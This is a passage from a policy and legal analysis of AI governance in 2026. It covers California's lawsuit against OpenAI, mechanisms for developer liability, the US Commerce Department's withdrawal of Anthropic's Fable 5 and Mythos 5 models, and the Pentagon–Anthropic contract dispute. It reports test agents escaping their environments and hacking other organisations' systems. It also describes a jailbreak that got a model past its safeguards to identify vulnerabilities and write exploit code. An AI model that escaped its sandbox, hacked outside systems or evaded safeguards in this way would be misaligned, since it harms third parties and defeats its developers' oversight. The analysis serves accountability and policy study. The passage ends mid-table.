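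The second claim, public nuisance, does not depend on promises. California law defines a nuisance broadly, as anything that harms health or interferes with people's enjoyment of their lives or property. A nuisance is public when it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state must show that the interference is substantial and unreasonable, and that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in causing it. Lawyers used to bring such claims mostly over things like polluted rivers and blocked roads, but in *People v. ConAgra Grocery Products* (2017) a California appeal court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for use inside homes although they knew it was poisonous. The companies had to help pay to make the houses safe.

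That precedent helps Bonta because the remedy targeted future harm. But lead paint was already on the walls of many houses, whereas the Hugging Face attack reached one company's internal data. The state therefore has to rely on the danger of further attacks, and the complaint alleges that any product or service that uses a computer system or an internet connection could be at risk. A judge may hesitate to call such a diffuse risk a nuisance, though more than 80 losses of control would make it look much less speculative than one would.

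Neither claim requires malice. Clement Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had none. *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that the main US hacking law requires proof of intent, so a lack of malice would probably matter in a prosecution under that law. A company that carelessly lets an agent break into a computer has not obviously intended the break-in, and nobody can prosecute the agent.

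The state asks the judge to make OpenAI change its practices, give up profits from the risky ones and restore money that people or organisations lost. It also wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible. The total depends almost entirely on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 losses of control once against each of the two OpenAI companies named in the complaint, the penalties would come to $400,000. If it counted one violation for each of a million customers who had read a misleading promise, a single defendant could owe $2.5bn. In 2022 an appeal court upheld penalties of about $302m under the same law against Johnson & Johnson for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

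An order to change practices could matter more than the money. To write it, a judge would have to specify what safe testing requires, such as how closely staff must watch an agent and when they must stop a test. Judges can appoint experts or approve terms the two sides negotiate, but they have no permanent technical staff to check whether a developer is complying a year later.

### Harm without a release

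The decisions that mattered were which safeguards OpenAI should switch off for the test, how well to isolate it, who should watch it, and whether to carry on after the escapes in May. None of these was a decision to release a model, so a law requiring an official's approval for every release would not have applied. California's requirement that developers publish a report with each release did not apply either. The state's frontier law covers internal use mainly through the developer's own framework and its reports to the state.

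Most earlier lawsuits against OpenAI concern a product already on sale. Florida sued over ChatGPT in June 2026, and its Attorney General alleges that OpenAI put speed to market ahead of users' safety. ChatGPT's users had chosen to use it, even if they did not know the risks, but Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test, so it is clearly an affected community.

An OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". The delay of about three months is arguably worse than the breach, because a government cannot fix the vulnerability or warn patients about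 an intrusion it doesn't know about.

A deadline for reporting would solve only part of this problem. Anthropic also told governments about its agents' actions months late, and Kahn writes that it seems to have discovered them only recently, while reviewing old logs. If the law counts 15 days from discovery, a developer that reads its logs once a year can report an incident a year late and still comply. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that the White House's new AI task force demanded on 9 October that companies disclose incidents immediately, but did not specify the consequences of delay.

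The European Union faces a similar question about conduct before release. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in December 2026 that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Both companies had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the EU's AI Act does not apply, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (October 2026). The act excludes research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market or into service, and OpenAI was testing experimental models.

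The Commission has two possible replies. The first is that the exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which would include a test that reached Hugging Face's servers. But "real-world conditions" seems to mean a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant to keep its test inside. The second reply, which seems stronger, is that the act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise from a model's development. OpenAI has such models on the market, but it is less clear whether the duty extends to a separate experimental model that it has never sold.

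If the exemption does apply, Europeans harmed by a test would have to rely on ordinary national law. The Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, and the revised Product Liability Directive covers products that a company has already put on the market or into service. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discuss the gap that the withdrawal left and the case for a new European approach.

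### Why the developer should pay

OpenAI controlled every important part of the test. It chose the models, removed the safeguards, built the environment and decided who would watch. Hugging Face, like every other organisation on the internet, could only defend its own servers. Under Hirschoff and Calabresi's standard, OpenAI was the cheapest cost avoider. Pausing one evaluation in May would have delayed its work, while the alternative was for thousands of potential victims to prepare for an attack they had no reason to expect.

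Liability also works when nobody in government has foreseen the fault. An official writing safety rules in early 2026 would have had to predict how a test might go wrong, and would probably have missed something. A developer that expects to pay for any harm has a reason to search for faults itself, and has far better information than the official. This is why some opponents of regulation favour liability. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September 2026, "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable" (quoted in Stanciuc).

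A developer could object that it did not foresee the fault either. Matthias thought that nobody could justly be held responsible for a learning machine's acts if nobody could predict them. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law usually requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not the precise way it came about. A company that tests agents for hacking ability can foresee that an escaped agent might hack someone. The agents' unpredictability is then part of the known risk and a reason to take more care. Since January 2026, California's law AB 316 has also barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the AI caused the harm autonomously (Srinivasan, 2026).

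People who support developer liability disagree about how strict it should be. A negligence rule requires the victim to prove that the developer took too little care, while strict liability makes the developer pay even if it was careful. Kahn compares a developer under strict liability to the owner of a tiger, who in many places must pay if the tiger hurts someone, whatever precautions the owner took. California's case does not depend on strict liability, because the state alleges that OpenAI knew about the danger and went ahead.

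The difference matters more to victims who lack the state's powers. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a summary of a model law from a group that campaigns on AI risks, argues that victims cannot prove negligence when the developer holds the evidence. The California case partly supports this. If an attorney general with subpoenas received little more than blog posts, as Bonta alleges, a small company would probably do no better before a lawsuit. Once a case is under way, though, a judge can order the defendant to hand over documents, so proving negligence is hard but not impossible.

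Congress has several proposals before it. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have a bill about models' ability to hack. Representative Lori Trahan has drafted the CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act would apply product liability law to AI systems and let the federal government, states and private parties sue, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary.

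| Proposal | When the developer would be liable | Would it cover the Hugging Face attack? |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Murphy bill | It fails to put reasonable limits on its models' hacking skills | Perhaps, if the bill covers models in testing |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Its model causes harm, even if it took reasonable care | Perhaps, if the bill covers models in testing |
| AI LEAD Act | Its product is defective or unreasonably dangerous, or it failed to warn users or broke a warranty | Doubtful, because OpenAI was not selling the experimental models |
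| Future of Life Institute's model law | A frontier model causes a catastrophe, even if the developer took reasonable care | No, because the harm was far too small |

The institute's model law would apply only if a model caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1bn of property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Deployers and users would be exempt, and a developer could not use a contract to make its customers pay the damages. If several frontier developers contributed to the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies would divide it among themselves.

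### Proof and the deployer's part

Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness, but a victim must still prove that a particular model caused the harm. Hugging Face did not know whose agent had attacked it until OpenAI came forward. A developer that kept poor logs or stayed quiet might never be identified, so it would have little to fear from any liability rule.

It is harder to prove that a model caused harm when a person used it. Suppose a terrorist makes a poison with help from a model, a textbook and two websites. The developer will argue that the terrorist would have succeeded without the model, and the victims' families will have to show otherwise, perhaps years later and after the developer has retired the model. This is hardly a problem in the Hugging Face case, because OpenAI has said that its models carried out the attack.

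The fear of lawsuits might also make developers search less thoroughly for problems. Bonta uses OpenAI's own admissions against it in his complaint, and a cautious lawyer at a rival might decide it is safer to write less down. Liability could also discourage developers from testing models without safeguards, which they need to do to find out what the models are capable of. It probably won't stop such tests altogether, since a company that releases a dangerous model without testing it could face a larger claim later. But liability works better alongside a duty to keep records and report incidents, so that companies don't benefit from being unaware of problems.

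The software industry's main objection is that strict liability suits AI badly, because the outcome depends heavily on how the deployer uses the tool. Craig Albright of the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, made this argument in December 2025 in BSA's *How Shared Responsibilities Keep AI Accountability Aligned With Innovation*. He argues that if a bakery undercooks its pies and people fall ill, nobody should blame the company that sold the eggs. BSA would instead give developers and deployers separate duties of care, as Colorado did, and hold each responsible for what it can control.

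The bakery example is persuasive when a hospital ignores an X-ray tool's warnings. It is much less persuasive when the eggs were already contaminated, as with a faulty model, which can harm the customers of many careful deployers at once. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI developed the models and was the only company using them, so BSA's principle would make it responsible. The state could probably show a breach of a duty of care on the facts OpenAI has admitted, and would not need strict liability.

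Rossini (2026) argues in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps in liability remain for AI agents, especially for model developers. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, says in Stanciuc's report that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". A duty of care is of limited use to a victim if no court has said what it requires, and Eastland says that few precedents define how careful a developer must be, or how to divide the blame between the developer and the person who instructed the agent.

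Others think courts can fill the gaps as cases arise. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, Maarten Herbosch of KU Leuven argues that AI agents call for targeted refinements of tort law rather than a fundamental overhaul. Relying on courts is plausible for frequent, moderate harms, which would soon produce precedents, but it is a poor plan for a catastrophe because the first case would come too late to protect the victims.

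Under the AI LEAD Act, deployers could be liable for misusing a system or modifying it without permission, but they could ask a court to dismiss them from a case if the developer was available and solvent, according to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). A victim would then usually sue the company best able to fix the model, but could still sue the deployer if that company had gone bankrupt. Kahn warns that strict liability for developers could curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' businesses. For example, a developer that had to pay for a hospital's mistakes might well prefer to run the diagnostic service itself.

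### When the developer cannot pay

A more basic limit of liability is that a company may be unable to pay for the harm it causes, as Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard, pointed out in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose a developer's model has a 1% chance of causing $500bn of harm. The expected harm is $5bn, so removing the risk would be worth up to $5bn. But a developer worth $100bn can lose no more than that, so its own expected loss is at most $1bn. It would therefore turn down a $2bn safeguard that removed the risk.

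A partial safeguard produces the same problem. In this example, the developer can choose between a basic safeguard and a thorough one:

| Safeguard | Cost | Chance of disaster | Cost plus expected harm to everyone | Cost plus expected loss to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 1% | $5bn | $1bn |
| Basic | $0.3bn | 0.5% | $2.8bn | $0.8bn |
| Thorough | $1.5bn | 0.2% | $2.5bn | $1.7bn |

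The thorough safeguard is best for society, but the developer saves money by choosing the basic one. Strict liability does not change its choice, and neither would a law that doubled the damages, because the developer could not pay them.

Even a developer worth more than $500bn might be unable to pay for the whole loss, because its share price would probably collapse after a disaster. Victims could then collect much less than the company was worth the day before. Start-ups are a bigger worry, because they have less to lose and may need to take risks to catch up.

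Lawmakers could require developers to carry insurance. An insurer would charge more for dangerous tests and might require better monitoring, which would restore some of the missing incentive. But the Future of Life Institute says that the worst harms would be too large for any insurer to cover, and Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability without a way to insure against it would discourage companies from using agents. If no insurer would sell the required policy, the requirement would amount to a ban. A ban may be right for some models, but a legislature should choose it openly.

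Weil proposes another solution in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. In the example above, $4bn of the expected harm falls on people whom the developer could never compensate. If the same fault also had a 20% chance of causing a minor incident first, punitive damages of $20bn for that incident would add the missing $4bn (20% of $20bn) to the developer's expected liability. A company worth $100bn could pay the $20bn.

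Weil's method works only if the precautions that prevent minor incidents also prevent disasters, and it would require a jury to estimate the probability of a disaster that did not happen. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. But Bonta's lawsuit cannot use Weil's method, because the Unfair Competition Law bases penalties on the number of violations, up to $2,500 each, and not on how much worse the attack might have been.

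## The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 order: a government withdraws a released model

A regulator can act much faster than California did when it sued OpenAI four months after the attack on Hugging Face came to light. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known US use of export controls to regulate a particular frontier model.

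### From launch to recall

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters that block most requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

The government's letter arrived at 5:21pm on a Friday. It covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign staff. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence.

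Researchers at Amazon, Anthropic's main cloud provider, had prompted the order. They had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities. For one of them, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit it.

Anthropic objected that the jailbreak was narrow and gave attackers nothing new. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that Anthropic tested on writing the exploit succeeded, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Anthropic also doubts that anyone can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. It argued that new releases would essentially stop across the industry if one narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a product.

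Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but the government has not published a competing account. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that on 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, cited "significant progress" in a letter allowing a set of US organisations to use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 came back only for US organisations the government had approved, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

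In the meantime, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The filter also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The order therefore led to a slightly less useful Fable 5, while an attacker could still get the same code from the other models.

### An export letter as a safety rule

The government published neither the order nor its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* concludes that Commerce most likely used the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. That act lets the department privately tell a company, in an "is-informed" letter, that it needs a licence for an activity that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has sent many such letters about chip sales to China, usually naming particular buyers, but an order covering every foreigner in the world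 had no precedent. Export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so a letter could cover Anthropic's foreign engineers in San Francisco.

Export law is poorly suited to a faulty safeguard because it sorts users by nationality. The order's terms would have let an American criminal keep using the jailbreak but barred a British hospital from using Fable 5 to fix its own software. The order worked as a general recall only because Anthropic could not separate American users from foreign ones.

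The order was also hard to challenge. Anthropic could have asked the same department for a licence, but the 2018 act exempts most decisions made under it from the law that courts ordinarily use to review federal agencies. Anthropic could still have brought a constitutional claim. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that restricting access to a model through its API, which customers' software uses to send it requests, would be a prior restraint, meaning a government ban on speech before it takes place. American courts rarely allow such bans. But a judge might well have deferred to the government on national security, and Anthropic chose to comply and negotiate.

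### Vetting before release

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order on vetting new models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order lets a developer ask whether a model it is still developing counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides this with the help of a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose.

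A draft in May had allowed 90 days, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Some officials had likened the plan to an "FDA for AI", after the US agency that approves medicines, but the final text says that nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or preclearance of AI models.

That sentence is a weaker commitment than it seems. It does not limit the government's powers under other laws, including export law, and under a later clause the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court. The letter to Anthropic did not contradict the text, but it made participation look much less voluntary.

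The government then asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest model at the time. OpenAI announced the model on 26 June and offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had given to officials. Park's *The Federal Gate* puts their number at about 20 and quotes a memo in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer networks. The government agreed to a broad launch on 8 July.

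No law required OpenAI to wait, but its main rival had just lost two products overnight. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the Anthropic order was an implicit threat to every other developer. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation makes a similar complaint in *What Should Be Done* (2026), which describes an involuntary approval system in which nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to pass. Lutnick himself wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

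The administration finished the detailed framework in early August and decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which relies on people briefed at the White House, gives the fullest account. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download. During the 30-day review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several parts of government take part and have encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release.

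The number of participating companies is unclear. In August, the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the participants (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*). The framework was still secret in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders did not know, including whether a participating company may share its model with foreign governments.

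Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Some smaller companies did not get that chance, and Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that they were unhappy about it. Kristian Stout, a scholar who welcomed the order's rejection of licensing, had warned in June that secret benchmarks could turn a voluntary review into a gate that favours established firms (ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026)).

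There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on them and hackers could learn which abilities worry the government most. Neither reason justifies keeping the deadlines, the definitions or the names of the deciding officials secret.

### The case for a regulator

Commerce officials had no financial stake in sales of Fable 5. They could also impose their decision, unlike an outside evaluator such as METR. They acted within days, which mattered because an attacker might have needed no longer than that.

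A regulator can also bind competitors. In the earlier example, competition pushed two developers to release immediately even though each had a fault to fix. An official who can order both to wait removes that pressure. Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* describes a similar effect in a mathematical model of a developer and a firm that builds on its work. Each chooses how much to spend on safety and performance, and a regulator can set a minimum safety standard for either or both. Well-chosen minimums for both can make the product safer and sometimes leave both firms better off, since each knows that the other must contribute. A weak minimum for the second firm alone can make the product less safe than no rule at all, because the developer may cut more safety than the second firm adds.

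Commerce did not use this advantage in June, when it made one company wait while its rivals kept selling models that could write the same exploit.

Even an impartial American regulator could bind only companies within its jurisdiction. A few weeks after the order, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model and then published the weights, which nobody can recall once people have copied them. The power to block a release is therefore most useful when the leading American models can do something dangerous that open models cannot. Mythos 5 may well have met that condition, though the behaviour that Amazon found in Fable 5 apparently did not.

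The democratic argument is that voters can remove a president who makes bad decisions about AI but not the head of Anthropic. But an official who decides on a release becomes an actor in Bovens's sense and needs a forum too. Elections are an imprecise forum because voters judge a president on everything at once. In this case, neither voters nor the public experts who might have explained the decision to them had the reasons for it. Several senators had to write to the administration for critical information about its framework.

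A regulator with no profit motive may still not be independent. The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, which had led the Pentagon to label the company a supply-chain risk. Dean Ball, who had briefly worked for the administration, says in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) that he cannot tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security. The cybersecurity researcher Peter Girnus thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition. Girnus has a point about the marketing, but a regulator ought to base a recall on what a model can do.

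The NSA has a different conflict of interest. It decides which models the government should review, but it also breaks into foreign computer systems, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The Center for American Progress also worries about party politics. It describes a hypothetical case in which the administration lets the Republican National Committee use a new model before an election and shuts out the Democrats. There is no evidence that this has happened, but it is difficult to rule out because the list of trusted partners is secret.

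### Faults of the procedure and faults of regulators

The procedure caused most of what went wrong in June. A law could require the government to publish its reasons, submit any secret evidence to a judge in private, and apply the same test to every comparable model. It could also give the company a right of appeal with a short deadline. Regulators in other industries work under rules like these.

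It is harder to blame Commerce alone for the lack of a standard. Anthropic admits that the industry has no agreed way to measure how serious a jailbreak is, and it is drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score very low on added ability. A regulator could use the same scale but should check the scores itself, because every company helping to write the scale has products it would apply to.

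Thin evidence can justify a short suspension but not a long one. Suppose an official hears of a jailbreak that has a 2% chance of being serious, and that a serious one would cause $2bn of harm if the model stayed on sale. The expected harm is $40m. If a suspension costs users $10m a day, the official can justify up to four days while experts test the model. If they find that other models can do the same thing, the official should lift the suspension. The controls on Fable 5 lasted eighteen days, which would cost $180m at that rate. On these invented figures, Commerce would have been right to act on 12 June but wrong to keep the order for most of those eighteen days. A rule that an emergency order expires unless the government shows its evidence would prevent most of this excess.

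Regulators in general have other weaknesses, such as depending on companies for much of what they know. The government had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, but the jailbreak that alarmed it came from Amazon. More testers would help. The Commerce Department has a testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in May Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). A month later officials told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. The administration had also cut another agency with a role in the order, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, by a third, and the Brennan Center (2026) doubts its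 capacity.

Officials also have lopsided incentives. Say a model would bring its users $200m of benefits and has a 1% chance of causing $5bn of harm. The expected harm is $50m, so the public would gain on average from the release. But an official who would lose her job after a disaster, and would get no credit for the benefits, has a strong reason to block it. Political pressure can push the other way. An administration that treats leadership in AI as a national goal, as this one does, may let a dangerous model through to stay ahead of China.

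A developer will appeal if the government blocks its model without good reason, but it won't appeal a mistaken approval, so courts can correct only the first error. The people who bear the risk would need a way to challenge approvals, and they could hardly use it while the tests and the reasons for the decision are secret.

### The designs before Congress

Just Security points out that the administration could not lawfully have created mandatory licensing without authority from Congress. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) argues that the executive order has nevertheless built what a binding system would need most, a government benchmark that can show when a model has become dangerous. Members of Congress have proposed several ways to use that kind of evidence.

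| Proposal | What the government could do | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| House discussion draft, June 2026 | Fine developers up to $1m a day for breaking safety requirements | Whether fines would stop a dangerous release |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | Block the release of an unsafe model | Who would run the tests |
| FRONTIER Act, revised November 2026 | Order a developer to correct a fault, and assign its evaluators | How quickly a correction could follow a discovery |
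| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Use emergency powers | What would count as an emergency, and for how long |

John Thune, the Senate majority leader, is negotiating the Senate's draft AI bill with Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. The senators had not published a text, so *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on the bill's terms. Developers would have a duty of care requiring them to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block certain models it judged unsafe, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. Klobuchar wants developers to work with government experts who verify and test the models.

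This would fix two of the problems from June. It would apply to all the most advanced models, which Reuters took to mean those of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and it would provide a clear way to appeal. The blocking power would not have covered the internal test behind the Hugging Face attack. Mark and Scher's First Amendment objection would also apply to a statutory blocking power, though clear criteria and quick court review would make the power easier to defend.

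Representative Lori Trahan drafted both the FRONTIER Act and the CLAIM Act, which covers liability. The FRONTIER Act's corrective orders suit a case like Fable 5 better than a ban does. The government could have ordered Anthropic to block Amazon's technique while the model stayed on sale, so that customers got the new filter without losing the model for 18 days. A corrective order is not enough, though, when nobody knows how to fix the fault. Assigned evaluators would be more independent, because a tester who does not rely on the developer for the next contract has less reason to be lenient.

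The emergency powers in the SAFE AI Act outline are the closest of the four to what Commerce did. Such a power has more support than the anger over the June order suggests. Anthropic objected to its own treatment but said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The Center for American Progress thinks the president may need a temporary power to restrict a model, provided the law requires disclosure, lets companies go to court and perhaps lets Congress overrule the decision. The dispute is mostly about those conditions. A law would probably work better than any one of these powers alone if it combined a suspension of a few days with corrective orders and kept the outright block for faults that a developer could not fix.

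### What would happen to the states' laws

Federal rules could also displace the state laws on safety frameworks. An earlier executive order directed federal agencies to challenge state AI regulation, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a single national standard, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The Senate draft would also override state AI laws.

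The House draft, which Trahan wrote with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the most detailed. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would set aside state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. It would turn the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law, and state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Developers with revenue above $500m would publish frameworks much like the ones they publish now, but face heavier penalties. A 30-day breach could cost $30m, which is 6% of revenue for a company just above the threshold, compared with a maximum of $1m for a violation in California.

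One national rule makes sense for a model that is identical in every state, and a large fine from one authority is worth more than small ones from three. Brad Carson, a former congressman who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the House draft would turn the present minimum into a maximum and stop states from dealing with new harms. The events of 2026 strengthen his objection. The federal government recalled a model over a jailbreak that added little to what other models could do, while California sued OpenAI over agents that had broken into another company's systems. That lawsuit would probably survive the draft, because it rests on general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than a law about developing AI. A state that wanted to set stricter rules for such tests in advance would probably have to wait three years.

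## The Pentagon and Anthropic: a buyer disputes the limits of use

When the US government recalled Fable 5 in June 2026, it was already in court with Anthropic over a dispute about the Pentagon's use of Claude. The Pentagon, an Anthropic customer, had been using Claude on terms that ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In February it demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from its contractors' work on them. A federal court in California threw out one version of the designation in August, and an appeals court in Washington upheld another in September.

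### How a contract limits use

AI companies usually sell permission to use a model rather than the model itself, and the contract can make deployment limits a condition of that permission. If the customer reaches the model through another firm, that firm has to accept the limits and pass them on. A seller that discovers a breach can sue or stop supplying the model. Buyers can also set conditions, such as requiring notice before the seller replaces the model with a new version.

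The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two other ways Anthropic restricts Claude. Training makes the model refuse some requests, and the commercial version has safeguards that detect harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. Both work regardless of whether the customer knows the contract's terms. Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, has only a monitor that scores the risk of each prompt. The monitor cannot intervene, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. Judge Rita Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see how the Pentagon was using the model.

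The military terms were already looser than the commercial ones. By January 2026 they allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, and Anthropic had agreed to drop most of the restrictions that remained.

Anthropic gave a different kind of reason for each of the two limits it kept. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake could be. That is a developer's warning about its own product, like the software firm's rule that its X-ray tool is for adults only. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that AI makes possible kinds of monitoring that existing law was not written to address. The company may be right, but a legislature, rather than a software firm, should decide how closely a government may watch its citizens. Until Congress acts, though, a contract that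 permits "all lawful uses" leaves the Pentagon's own lawyers to decide what is lawful, often in secret.

### From a contract dispute to a security risk

Accounts of the dispute give different dates for the designation, partly because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced it four days before he formally made it, and partly because he used two laws. The court documents give this sequence for 2026:

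| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Hegseth orders "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Amodei until 5pm on 27 February to accept it |
| 26 February | Amodei publicly refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology; Hegseth announces the designation and tells military contractors to end all business with the company |
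| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic under two laws |
| 4 March | Anthropic receives notice |
| 5 or 6 March | The Pentagon's chief information officer orders staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days |
| 9 March | Anthropic sues in California and petitions the appeals court in Washington |
| 26 March | The California court suspends the measures before it |
| 8 April | The appeals court declines to suspend the other designation |
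| 27 August | The California court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The appeals court rules for the Pentagon, 2–1 |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear the case |

Lin dates the removal order to 5 March, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court dates it to 6 March. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it did not receive one of the 3 March determinations until 19 March, ten days after it went to court.

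At the February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and did not call it unsafe or insecure. He threatened either to designate Anthropic a risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which would have meant declaring the company essential to national security and forcing it to supply Claude without the limits. It is hard to see how both threats could have been justified.

Hegseth announced the designation before the written case for it was complete. That case was a four-page memo dated 2 March by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Pentagon rules assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, who had no part in the negotiations. Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in the memo. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very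 close here".

### Two laws and two rulings

Lin's case concerned an older law on defence purchasing, which defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. The appeal concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers "any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it, for instance to deny its use. That act allows a company to seek review only in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington.

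| Question | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
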